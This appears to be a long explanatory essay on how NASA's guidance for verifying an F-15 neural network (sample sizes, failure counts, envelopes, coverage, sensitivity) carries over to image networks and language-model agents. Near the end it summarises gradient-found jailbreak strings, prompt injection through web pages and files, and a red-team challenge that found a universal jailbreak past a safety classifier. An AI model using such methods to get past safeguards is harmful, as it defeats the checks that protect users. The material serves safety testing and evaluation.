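N is no better defined, because it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. The model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so it produces fewer of them. The paper notes that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the developers compared, so switching to one of those would raise N by at least a fifth.

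Even if the count is agreed, tokens are not independent examples. The next token after "the Eiffel Tower is in" is easy to guess, and a thousand web pages that repeat the sentence add very little information. Tokens also do not come from one fixed distribution. The Motif developers began with 19 datasets, increased the number to 57 during training, and kept changing the proportion of each in the training mix.

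The allowed error has no clear equivalent either. Many next words can be acceptable, so a wrong guess about the next token isn't a mistake in the way that misreading a digit is. Users usually care whether an answer is true or an agent has finished its task, not whether the model predicted the next token. DeepSeek also trained its models further after this stage, with reinforcement learning among other methods, and the table leaves out that data even though it affects how the models act.

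For these reasons, the rule fails for general-purpose agents and would be a poor guide for anyone buying or regulating one. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Under NASA's rule, K3 would need 280 trillion tokens for a 1% error, more than eight times what DeepSeek used for Pro. Nobody could tell from that figure how well K3 performs any task.

### Networks with more weights than examples

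The theory behind the rule sets a limit that holds for every possible choice of weights, including the worst. But training doesn't pick weights at random from all the possibilities, as Reed and Marks described in 1999. Engineers usually start a network with small weights, which make its output smooth and almost linear, and the output becomes more complicated as the weights grow during training. A large network can also represent a simple function. The complexity of the function the network has learned is what matters, and the number of weights is a poor measure of it.

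The 2002 report itself gives a reason not to use the fewest weights. In a passage on slow training, Mackall and colleagues note that the smallest adequate network may need a very specific set of weights that is hard to find. Larger networks have more ways to fit the data, so they may be easier to train and less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes. With the correct labels, it classified well over 80% of new photographs correctly. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. The number of weights and the number of examples were the same in both cases,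 so neither can explain why the network generalised in one and not in the other.

Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, known as double descent, in 2019. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example. Classical theory predicts this rise, which is the reason for NASA's advice. But as the network grows further, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

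The advice to use few weights is still reasonable for the F-15, where the network had to fit into 512 kilobytes of program memory. Baum and Haussler also gave some support for removing weights by showing that a network in which training has set most weights to zero needs only slightly more data than one that was small from the start. The DeepSeek results are evidence against the advice for language models, since the model with more than five times as many weights was more accurate after training on almost the same amount of text.

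### Newer guarantees based on compression

Theorists have since looked for guarantees that depend on what a network has learned. One approach measures how briefly somebody could describe the trained network. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents the general theorem, in which engineers assign a weighting to every possible network before they see the data. If they use a code that describes the trained network in k bits, the theorem becomes:

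|true error − training error| ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the N examples must again be independent. The guarantee is strong for a network with a short description, however many weights it has.

A guarantee of this kind is far from useful for a large model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek stores most of the model's weights at four bits each. If all 1.6 trillion weights took four bits, the description would be 6.4 trillion bits long, or 800 gigabytes. If each of the 33 trillion training tokens counts as an independent example, the formula limits the difference between true and training error to 26 percentage points. It is more realistic to count whole documents as independent, and if they average 1,000 tokens, there are only 33 billion of them. The limit is then over 800 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot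 exceed 100%. Bringing the limit down to 5 points would require compressing the model to about 30 megabytes.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues used heavy compression to obtain guarantees better than random guessing for models with up to 849 million weights. The larger models had better guarantees. This is good evidence that language models do more than memorise their training text. It is of little use to a safety engineer, because the guarantees concern the prediction of text similar to the training data, and an agent that predicts such text accurately can still take a harmful action, such as deleting the wrong file.

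### Counting failures instead of weights

Mackall and colleagues also recommend testing the network on data independent of the training data, and this advice holds up much better. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Engineers who run n trials without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

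Three hundred trials without a failure are enough for a limit of 1%, and 30,000 for a limit of 0.01%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The calculation does not involve the number of weights, the number of training examples or the training method, so it applies to a tanh network with 141 weights and to a language model with a trillion. The recommendation therefore transfers in full if its premises hold: the system stays the same, somebody can recognise a failure, and the trials are independent draws from the conditions of actual use.

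What counts as a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose engineers film 100 one-minute approaches to a runway at 30 frames per second, and the network finds the runway in all 180,000 frames. If each frame were an independent trial, the failure rate would be below 0.0017%. But the frames from one approach share the same weather, light and runway, so if the network handles one frame, it will probably handle the next. Counting each approach as one trial gives 100 trials and an upper limit of 3%. Even that is optimistic if all the approaches were to the same airport.

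For an agent, a trial is a whole task. An agent that finishes 500 independent tasks without doing anything harmful has a harm rate below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for drafting letters, but it isn't for a product that carries out a million tasks a day, because a 0.6% harm rate would mean 6,000 harmful results.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation often needs much lower failure rates than these. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing cannot establish that a system meets such low rates. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running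 at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

They also examined whether engineers could find and fix faults, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

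This approach is even less promising for a neural network, because engineers cannot fix a fault by correcting a single faulty line of code. Mackall and colleagues observe that changing one weight can alter a network's response over the entire range of inputs. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, it may start failing on inputs it used to handle, so they have to restart the count of trials.

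Butler and Finelli allow an exception in principle for systems that engineers can test much faster than the systems run in use. The small F-15 network looks like a candidate. At 40 runs a second, it would run 1.44 million times in a 10-hour flight, so keeping the chance of failure during the flight to one in a billion requires a failure rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per run. To show that, engineers would need around 4 × 10¹⁵ random tests without a failure. Computers testing a billion inputs a second could run them in about 50 days.

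The result would be much weaker than it sounds, because it would hold only if the test inputs came in the same proportions as inputs in flight, and nobody knows those proportions nearly that accurately. Engineers also can't photograph or convincingly simulate 10¹⁵ approaches for the runway network, and an agent may take hours to complete one task.

Since Butler and Finelli treat software as a black box, their argument applies to neural networks as well as to ordinary programs. It also limits what engineers can gain by running two systems side by side. If their failures were independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 trials would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. Neural networks give a further reason to doubt it, because two networks trained on the same images are likely to fail on the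 same inputs.

### When the test is in the training data

Testing a network on separate data is useful only to the extent that the test data are independent of the training data. On the F-15, engineers could keep the two apart by choosing different angles. But the correct values in NASA's sample test data are interpolated from neighbouring training values, so the test mainly checks that the network interpolates in the same way. This suits a network meant to reproduce a table, but it would be a poor test of one that has to handle inputs unlike its training data.

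Engineers have to divide image data more carefully. If they shuffle all the frames from their 100 approaches and set aside a tenth for testing, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. They should set aside whole approaches instead, and preferably whole airports if the network has to work at airports it has not seen.

Keeping test data separate from training data is much harder with language models, because developers train them on trillions of tokens, many of them from the public internet, where tests also end up. The open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified, for example, publish both their code and their fixes. OpenAI reviewed the benchmark in 2026 and found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which it gave as one of its reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

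Leaked items make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has seen 200 of 500 test tasks and passes all of those from memory, but fails 20% of tasks that are new to it. It will fail 60 of the remaining 300, so its measured failure rate will be 12%. If a model with the same leak passes all 500 tasks, the 3/n limit should be 3/300, or 1%, rather than 0.6%. Engineers rarely know how many items have leaked. They can search the training data for exact copies, but reworded or translated versions are harder to find, and buyers usually can't search the data at all.

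Repeated use of the same test causes a similar problem without any leak. The 3/n limit applies to one system that engineers chose before seeing the results. If they test 1,000 versions and keep one that had no failures, that version may have passed by luck. To be 95% confident about whichever version they keep, they have to raise the limit to ln(1,000/0.05)/n, or about 9.9/n, so they need more than three times as many trials to reach the same limit. This correction assumes that they fixed all 1,000 versions before testing. Developers who use each round of results to decide how to train the next version are effectively training on the test, and they need new test items to measure how well the system works.

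## Covering the inputs and staying inside a known envelope

Many successful tests are still weak evidence about conditions the tests never included, so engineers also have to ask whether their data cover every condition in which the network will be used. Mackall and colleagues want training data that cover the entire domain to be learned and represent what the network will encounter in use.

On the F-15, engineers could follow this advice literally by dividing the ranges of the eight inputs into cells and looking for empty ones. This is much harder when the input is a photograph or a typed request.

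### The limits on the F-15 network

The pre-trained network worked in only part of the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude and attitude in which an aircraft can safely fly. The sample requirements restrict it to Mach 0.2 to 1.6 and 5,000 to 50,000 feet, and exclude the landing configuration. Software enforces such limits by clamping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit before it reaches the network. The table lists the limits for all eight inputs and how far engineers had to shift each input in a separate test.

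| Input | Range that reaches the network | Shift in the perturbation test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mach number | 0.2 to 1.6 | ±0.04 |
| Altitude | 5,000 to 50,000 feet | ±500 feet |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 20°, or to 14° when fast and low | ±2° |
| Sideslip angle | 0° to 10°, ignoring direction | ±2° |
| Stabilator | −30° to 15° | ±4° |
| Canard | −35° to 5° | ±4° |
| Rudder | 0° to 30°, ignoring direction | ±4° |
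| Aileron | −40° to 40° | ±4° |

The limits reflect knowledge of this particular aircraft. For example, the F-15's canards can deflect to 15 degrees, but its control schedule never takes them past 5, so the team left larger deflections out of the training data.

Inside the limits, Mackall and colleagues tell engineers to check for gaps in the wind-tunnel data and to test points between the training points, where the network interpolates. They also tell engineers to test the whole boundary of the domain, or a sufficient sample of it.

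The perturbation test imitates noise and sensor errors. Engineers start from two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet, and shift the inputs in small steps, such as 125 feet of altitude or a quarter of a degree of sideslip. Shifting one input at a time takes 120 tests per condition. The requirements do not mention shifting several inputs together, and testing every combination would take about 3.7 billion tests per condition. The shifts around the two conditions cover about 0.25% of the permitted combinations of speed and altitude. The test is reasonable evidence about sensor errors at two typical points, but it adds very little coverage.

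### What clamping hides

A network can output almost anything when its inputs fall outside the range of its training data. Clamping stops the controller from relying on those outputs, but it does not stop the aircraft itself from going past the limit.

The training data sample in the 2002 report shows how large the resulting error can be. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the coefficient in the sample is −0.0044 at 10 degrees of sideslip and −0.0071 at 15. If the aircraft sideslips at 15 degrees, the network receives 10 and returns about −0.0044. The error is 37% of the correct value and about 18% of the coefficient's range in the sample, which exceeds the 15% limit even if the network reproduces its training data perfectly. The requirements do not call for a warning when this happens, so the controller would use the value like any other.

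Clamping can also create a sudden jump in the network's input. The upper limit on angle of attack is 20 degrees if the aircraft is at Mach 0.85 or slower, or at 25,000 feet or higher, and 14 degrees otherwise. If an aircraft at 20,000 feet with an angle of attack of 18 degrees accelerates from Mach 0.85 to 0.86, the input drops from 18 degrees to 14, although the real angle has not changed.

Limits can also be wrong for where the aircraft flies. Schumann warned that restricting the elevation can be dangerous if an aircraft has to operate below sea level, as in Death Valley. The F-15 network's floor of 5,000 feet is above most of the world's runways, including the one at Edwards Air Force Base, where NASA flew the aircraft. This did no harm while the network was used only well above the ground, but it would matter if someone reused the network for landing.

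Such a person would also lack some of the necessary records. Some sub-networks had large errors or grew too big, so the team reduced their envelopes to avoid the difficult regions. According to a note in the requirements, "no data exists" on which sub-networks were affected, so the published limits do not guarantee that all 44 outputs are valid throughout the range. Better record-keeping would have prevented this problem, and sending a flag with each clamped value would have prevented silent errors. Detecting unfamiliar inputs that fall within range is harder and depends on monitoring the network while it runs.

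### How many inputs there are

Each F-15 sub-network has at most five inputs, so testing 20 levels of each input takes at most 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. Even the F-15's own processor, at 40 runs a second, could run them all in about 22 hours. Testing all eight inputs together at 20 levels each would take 25.6 billion combinations.

The training sets ranged from roughly 500 to 100,000 records, about the sizes that coarser grids would produce. Three inputs at eight levels each make 512 records, and five inputs at ten levels each make 100,000.

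Tests can cover only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs to an image network or a language model. Image networks often work with pictures reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. A colour picture of that size consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible pictures, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

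Covering the inputs is easier than these counts imply, because a camera could produce almost none of the possible pictures. If an aircraft approaches a particular runway in fixed light and weather, the picture depends on six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. Varying the sun, the weather and the runway adds more numbers, but still far fewer than the 150,528 pixel values. Engineers need to cover only the small, highly structured part of the space that real inputs occupy.

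This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on engineers knowing which factors matter. If their list leaves out wet tarmac or a dirty lens, the data will look more complete than they are. Second, the network still produces outputs for inputs outside the structured part. A picture with a few faulty pixels lies just outside it, and training on clean pictures may do little to control the network's output there.

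The number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard they are to cover. There are far more possible pictures than 1,000-token prompts, yet engineers can describe the pictures from a landing camera with a fairly short list of physical factors. Nobody has found a similar list for everything people might type.

### The operational design domain

Aviation engineers now write down such lists as an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. Agogino and colleagues define it as an abstract description of the component's input space, taken from its requirements. The ODD is closely linked to the older idea of an envelope, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses an aircraft's flight envelope as its example.

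In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning, engineers first define the operating conditions of the whole system. They then refine these into the ODD for the learned component, adding any parameters that affect its input, which for a camera could include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's range can be narrower than the system's. For instance, a landing system might operate in fog while its runway detector is designed only for clear air, so something else has to take over in fog.

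EASA also allows one parameter's range to depend on another, as the F-15's limit on angle of attack depended on speed and altitude. In exceptional cases, the component's range can be wider than the system's if that improves performance. Mackall and colleagues similarly write in one passage that the F-15 network was trained and tested in a larger envelope than the one it operated in, but they give a different account in their appendix.

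The biggest change from the F-15 is that the list no longer contains the network's actual inputs. The F-15 network took altitude as a number, so software could clamp it. The runway network receives only pixels, and "light rain" is a condition in the world. Clamping the pixels wouldn't help, because even an image with no runway in it has pixel values between 0 and 255. A separate sensor or person has to establish whether it is raining lightly, and engineers have to decide where light rain ends.

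### Is the runway data complete and representative?

EASA asks for data that are both complete, meaning they cover every relevant part of the ODD, and representative, meaning they follow the right distribution. If a tenth of an airline's landings are at night, a test set of 1,000 landings with only one at night might pass a crude check of completeness, but it would not be representative. A set with 100 night landings would match the proportion but could still be incomplete, for example if it had no night landings in snow.

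The two aims can conflict. Engineers who collect extra snowy landings to fill a gap make snow more common in their data than it is in service, so they have to correct the proportions before estimating a failure rate.

To check whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, so that the ODD becomes a set of multidimensional boxes, and counting the data points in each box. A runway detector might have ten intervals each for distance, sideways offset and height above the ideal approach path. With six times of day, five levels of visibility, four kinds of precipitation and five types of runway surface, that makes 600,000 boxes. An approach passes through all ten distances but may stay in the same interval for everything else. If so, a hundred approaches would fill at most 1,000 boxes, or 0.17%, however many frames the camera recorded.

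An actual count from a simpler problem gave a similarly low figure. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examined VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has only five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into intervals produced 55,296,000 combinations.

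Stefani and colleagues reduced the number in two stages. They first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed encounters that could not become dangerous. If h is the difference in altitude in feet and τ the time in seconds until the aircraft are closest, a near collision is possible only if:

|h| ≤ 100 + (3,200/60) τ

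Here a separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision, and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest the aircraft can climb or descend. With ten seconds left, for example, only altitude differences of up to about 630 feet matter. Removing the other cases, and encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations. The team's existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%.

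The low figure doesn't mean the earlier tests were poor, since nobody had designed them for coverage, and the method produces a useful list of missing cases. But the second stage is more convincing than the first, because an aircraft physically can't cross 1,500 feet in ten seconds at that speed. The first stage made a far larger reduction, 99.7%, by assuming that the other aircraft flies level, which real aircraft often don't. Because the engineers excluded the other cases before calculating coverage, the final percentage could reach 100 without a single test against a climbing aircraft.

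Even full coverage would not show that the system works. Stefani and colleagues count a box as covered after a single test, whatever the result, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A box labelled "dusk, light rain, worn markings" contains a huge number of pictures, and success on one does not show that the system can handle the others.

Representativeness is easier to check for quantities that engineers can measure. EASA lists standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, for comparing the distribution of altitude, time of day or image brightness in a data set with the expected one. It warns that such parameters may not capture enough detail for images, since nobody can specify every possible background. One alternative is a separate program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the ODD, but engineers still have to think of suitable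 examples from outside the ODD to test it on.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find out which of these methods work. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tested methods on collision avoidance, air traffic speech and photographs of aircraft damage. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors. All gave "fuzzy" information that needed rigorous expert analysis, and the tests on speech data produced nothing helpful. Galibert and colleagues still found the results encouraging overall and rejected few methods. They did not test a runway detector, but the damage photographs pose a similar problem, so there is little reason to expect more decisive results for runways.

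*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA still does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives. The purpose of NASA's recommendation therefore applies to the runway detector too, but meeting it takes different evidence. F-15 engineers could inspect a grid of the network's own inputs, while runway engineers need a reviewed list of conditions, a count of the data for each combination of conditions, and expert judgement about whatever the list omits.

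### Coverage inside the network

A list of outside conditions may also miss differences that affect the network. Stefani and colleagues point out that similar inputs can produce very different values inside a network, and vice versa. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of the network itself the tests exercise.

The idea comes from ordinary software. Programs contain branches, such as "if the landing gear is down, do this", and testers record which branches their tests have run because an untested branch could contain any mistake. This measure is almost useless for neural networks, because the program does the same multiplications and additions for every input. The 2017 paper *DeepXplore*, by Pei and colleagues, found that ten images were enough to run all the code of the networks it studied.

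Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

The ten images that ran all the code covered less than 34% of the neurons. *DeepGauge* (2018) introduced finer measures of coverage. One divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. These measures closely resemble NASA's advice to test between the training points and along the boundary, but they apply to neurons instead of inputs.

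Researchers hoped that tests with higher coverage would find more faults. Early results seemed to support this, but those studies had searched for adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argued that this search had probably found the faults and that high coverage had contributed little.

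Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated sets of test images with methods that rewarded higher coverage. Higher coverage tended to go with fewer detected faults and less natural images. The tests also pushed the network's answers towards a narrower range of classes.

A plausible reason is that coverage measures only whether a test runs the faulty code. In ordinary software, the test reveals the fault only if the fault also corrupts the program's internal state and the corruption reaches the output. In a neural network, even the first condition is doubtful, because an error usually comes from many weights acting together and there may be no faulty neuron to reach. Engineers can still use low neuron coverage to spot a repetitive set of tests, but high coverage is poor evidence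 of safety and can't replace the missing grid of inputs.

### Why a general-purpose model has no envelope

An ODD for a general-purpose model would need parameters that describe any request. Language, length and subject are easy to name, but "delete the old backups" and "delete the only backups" are the same on all three, and only the second would be a disaster. A grid is useful when situations in the same box are similar enough that testing one gives evidence about the others. A runway looks much the same from 990 metres as from 1,000, but changing one word of a request can reverse its meaning.

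The reply that real inputs are highly structured is also less reassuring for text, because attackers don't have to write in ordinary sentences as most people do. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found strings of mostly meaningless characters that made several chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Testing only on natural language would not have found these strings.

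Besides the user's request, an agent reads web pages, files and the output of programs. Many of these are written by people the user has never met, and they can contain their own instructions. The agent's actions also determine what it reads next. If it opens one folder instead of another, it will get different inputs for the rest of the task, so the inputs could vary even if the list of user requests were fixed.

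Some software does limit the length of an input, and this can cause the same kind of silent error as in the F-15. If a contract is too long for a model, the surrounding program may cut off the end and send the rest. The model could then give a sensible summary that leaves out a penalty clause on the last page. Rejecting the document or telling the user about the cut would be safer.

NASA's recommendation to cover the entire domain therefore fails for an agent that accepts any request. It can still serve its purpose if a company restricts the model to one job. For reading invoices, engineers could list the languages, currencies, page layouts and scan qualities, and look for missing combinations much as they would for a runway detector. They would also need to test invoices containing text that tries to give the model instructions, because suppliers could still print such text.

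### Policies, task lists and red-teaming

Developers of general-purpose models use several partial substitutes for an envelope. One is a usage policy, which states what people may not do with a model, such as plan an attack. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for, and usage policies help answer that question. But a policy is a rule for users, and a forbidden request still reaches the model unless something blocks it.

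Task taxonomies divide a model's possible uses into categories so that developers can sample from each. GDPval, for example, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. This is better than testing whatever comes to mind, and it can reveal obvious gaps, such as a medical product that nobody has tested on nursing. But nobody can show that the categories are complete, and a few tasks from an occupation are weak evidence of how the model will handle everything its members might ask.

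Developers can also build the categories from real use. *Clio* (2024), from Anthropic, describes a system that groups similar conversations and summarises each group. The company applied it to a million conversations with its Claude models. This can uncover uses that no one had predicted. To protect privacy, however, the system discards groups that are too small, so its summaries can leave out the rare uses that a safety engineer would want to know about.

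In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model fail. In an afternoon, they can find failures that a random sample of ordinary requests might not contain in a year. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of a system meant to block dangerous chemical and biological information without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public for several days in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

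The two results came from different versions, so the second does not prove that the first group overlooked something. It does show why hours of red-teaming can't be converted into a failure rate. The testers were not a random sample of users, their attempts were not independent, and a successful method can spread online and quickly become common.

Sampling real use avoids the first of these problems, but the 3/n limit means that detecting rare failures takes many samples. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, engineers need about 300,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 1,000 requests give them only a 1% chance.

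Jones and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried to reduce the number of tests needed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the probability that each request would lead to the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability can differ greatly between requests, so the highest one in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows and becomes more likely to include an unusually risky request. The rise followed a regular pattern, which they used to predict the risk for larger numbers of requests. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the team had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

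That is much better than waiting for a failure to appear. A developer could test 1,000 requests and make a reasonable estimate for a million, if it already knows which behaviour to look for. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so if a new jailbreak becomes popular after the test, the developer has to collect new requests and start again.

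## Analysing the trained network: sensitivity, proofs and readable rules

Even well-chosen tests leave the inputs between them unchecked, so engineers following the NASA guidance also study the trained network itself. A network is a formula with known weights, so engineers can calculate how it behaves around a test point and sometimes prove what it does throughout a region. This works if the network is smooth, meaning its output changes gradually with its input, and small enough for the calculations to finish.

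### Derivatives, scaling and condition numbers

Schumann's appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues measures a network's sensitivity by its derivatives, which state how fast each output changes with each input. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons:

yₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ tanh(zⱼ), where zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

∂yₖ/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ wⱼᵢ (1 − tanh²(zⱼ))

Here the w's are the weights into the hidden neurons and the v's are the weights out of them. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For an F-15 sub-network with five inputs and one output, the Jacobian has only five numbers at each flight condition, so engineers can plot them and look for peaks.

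Schumann analysed the sensitivity of the small network that reproduces a surface with a sharp step, after training it on 656 evenly spaced points. The sensitivity was low on the flat parts and high at the step, and the appendix advises a close analysis of that region. High sensitivity would be a warning anywhere else, but the true function is also steep at the step, so it is not an error there.

The appendix also uses sensitivity to save tests. If the network is right at a test point and its sensitivity there is low, engineers can treat a fairly large area around the point as correct. But this assumes that the network does nothing abrupt between test points, and training does not guarantee that. Suppose a network's input x is an angle in degrees and two of its neurons together contribute:

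tanh(1000(x − 3.05)) − tanh(1000(x − 3.06))

At 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, both this expression and its derivative are practically zero. At 3.055 degrees the expression is about 2, but an engineer who tested every tenth of a degree would see nothing wrong.

Badly scaled numbers cause other problems. Altitude in feet runs to tens of thousands while the Mach number stays below 5, so training may give too little weight to the Mach number even if the output depends heavily on it. Small outputs can make training stop too early. Schumann describes a pre-trained flight-control network whose training stopped with apparent success after only 100 iterations. The program was set to stop once the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001, and the correct outputs were so small that the network met this condition almost at once. For 100 examples with correct values of 0.001, a network that always returned zero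 would meet it, with a sum of 0.0001.

Even the function y = x can be hard to learn over a wide range. Schumann's example uses a single tanh neuron, y = v tanh(wx), which is nearly straight only close to zero. If x lies between −1 and 1, weights of about w = 0.055 and v = 18 keep the error below 0.001. If x runs from −1,000 to 1,000, w has to be about 0.0000017 and v about 577,000, and training may never reach these values. Rescaling the data first avoids the problem. This advice applies fully to large networks, and their developers routinely follow it.

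Schumann's other measure, the condition number, describes how awkward the training problem is. Close to a minimum, the training error is shaped like a bowl, with one dimension for each weight. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that engineers can also use to calculate confidence intervals, describes how steeply the bowl curves. Its eigenvalues λ are the curvatures along the bowl's main axes, and the condition number is their ratio:

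κ = λ_max / λ_min

Training converges easily when κ is near 1, because the loss surface is shaped like a round bowl. A large κ means the surface is a long, narrow valley, where a step long enough to make good progress along the floor overshoots in the steep direction across it, so training can oscillate or diverge.

The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. That is manageable for a network with 141 weights, but one with 138 million has about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ entries. The appendix suggests approximations that take less computation, but the condition number is still unsuitable as an acceptance test for some networks. If a network with one output has more weights than training examples and fits all of them exactly, some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero, because the weights can change slightly in some directions with almost no effect on the error. The condition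 number is then infinite, yet such networks can still generalise well. Even on the F-15, the condition number could indicate only whether training was likely to go smoothly, not whether the trained network was correct.

### Guaranteed bounds between test points

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, replaced the assumption of smoothness with a guarantee. Their networks did much the same job as the pre-trained F-15 network, standing in for lookup tables in safety-critical control, but the neurons calculated polynomials instead of tanh. The method limits the network's output and error for all possible inputs without testing every one. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how steep a function f can be. For any two inputs a and b:

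|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L |a − b|

The idea is easiest to follow with one input. Suppose this small tanh network replaces a table for angles x from 0 to 20 degrees:

y = 0.8 tanh(0.5x) − 0.3 tanh(0.2x − 1)

The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the first neuron can change the output by at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per degree and the second by at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. L is therefore 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. If the table never changes by more than 0.34 per degree, the difference between the network and the table changes by at most 0.46 + 0.34 = 0.8 per degree.

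Engineers then test the network every tenth of a degree, which takes 201 tests. Every possible input is within 0.05 degrees of a tested one, so its error can exceed the error at the nearest tested input by at most 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the largest measured error is 0.02, the error is no more than 0.06 anywhere in the range. With 801 tests, the limit falls to 0.03.

The method also handles the hidden spike at 3.055 degrees. The two neurons that produce it have a Lipschitz constant of 2,000 per degree, so engineers testing every tenth of a degree could rule out only errors above 100, and would know that their tests gave no useful guarantee.

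According to Hull and colleagues, the method formed the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying. The method suits the F-15 network well, because testing five inputs at 201 levels each takes about 328 billion tests, which computers running a billion tests a second would finish in under six minutes. NASA's advice on sensitivity therefore applies fully to the F-15 network, and a Lipschitz bound strengthens it.

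### Small changes that flip the answer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that deep image networks are not smooth in the way this analysis needs. The networks misclassified photographs that the researchers had altered too slightly for people to notice, now known as adversarial examples.

A single neuron can show how this happens. Engineers usually scale the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight of a tanh neuron is either 0.01 or −0.01, and somebody brightens each value with a positive weight by one step out of 255 and darkens each value with a negative weight by the same amount. The changes are too small to see, but they raise the neuron's sum by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which can move its output from −0.99 to 0.99.

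Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by only about 0.015, so a test with random noise would make this neuron look very stable. The F-15 perturbation test, which shifts one input at a time, would also miss the problem.

Derivatives do find it, because they show which way to change each pixel. They are still useful for finding failures in large networks, including language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so it can't change by a tiny amount, but a program can calculate derivatives for the numbers that represent the tokens. Zou and colleagues used these derivatives to find their strings of meaningless characters.

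Adversarial examples show that a network's correct answer on one picture does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical. This does not mean that a runway network will often fail, because nobody deliberately adjusts every pixel of a landing camera's images in normal service.

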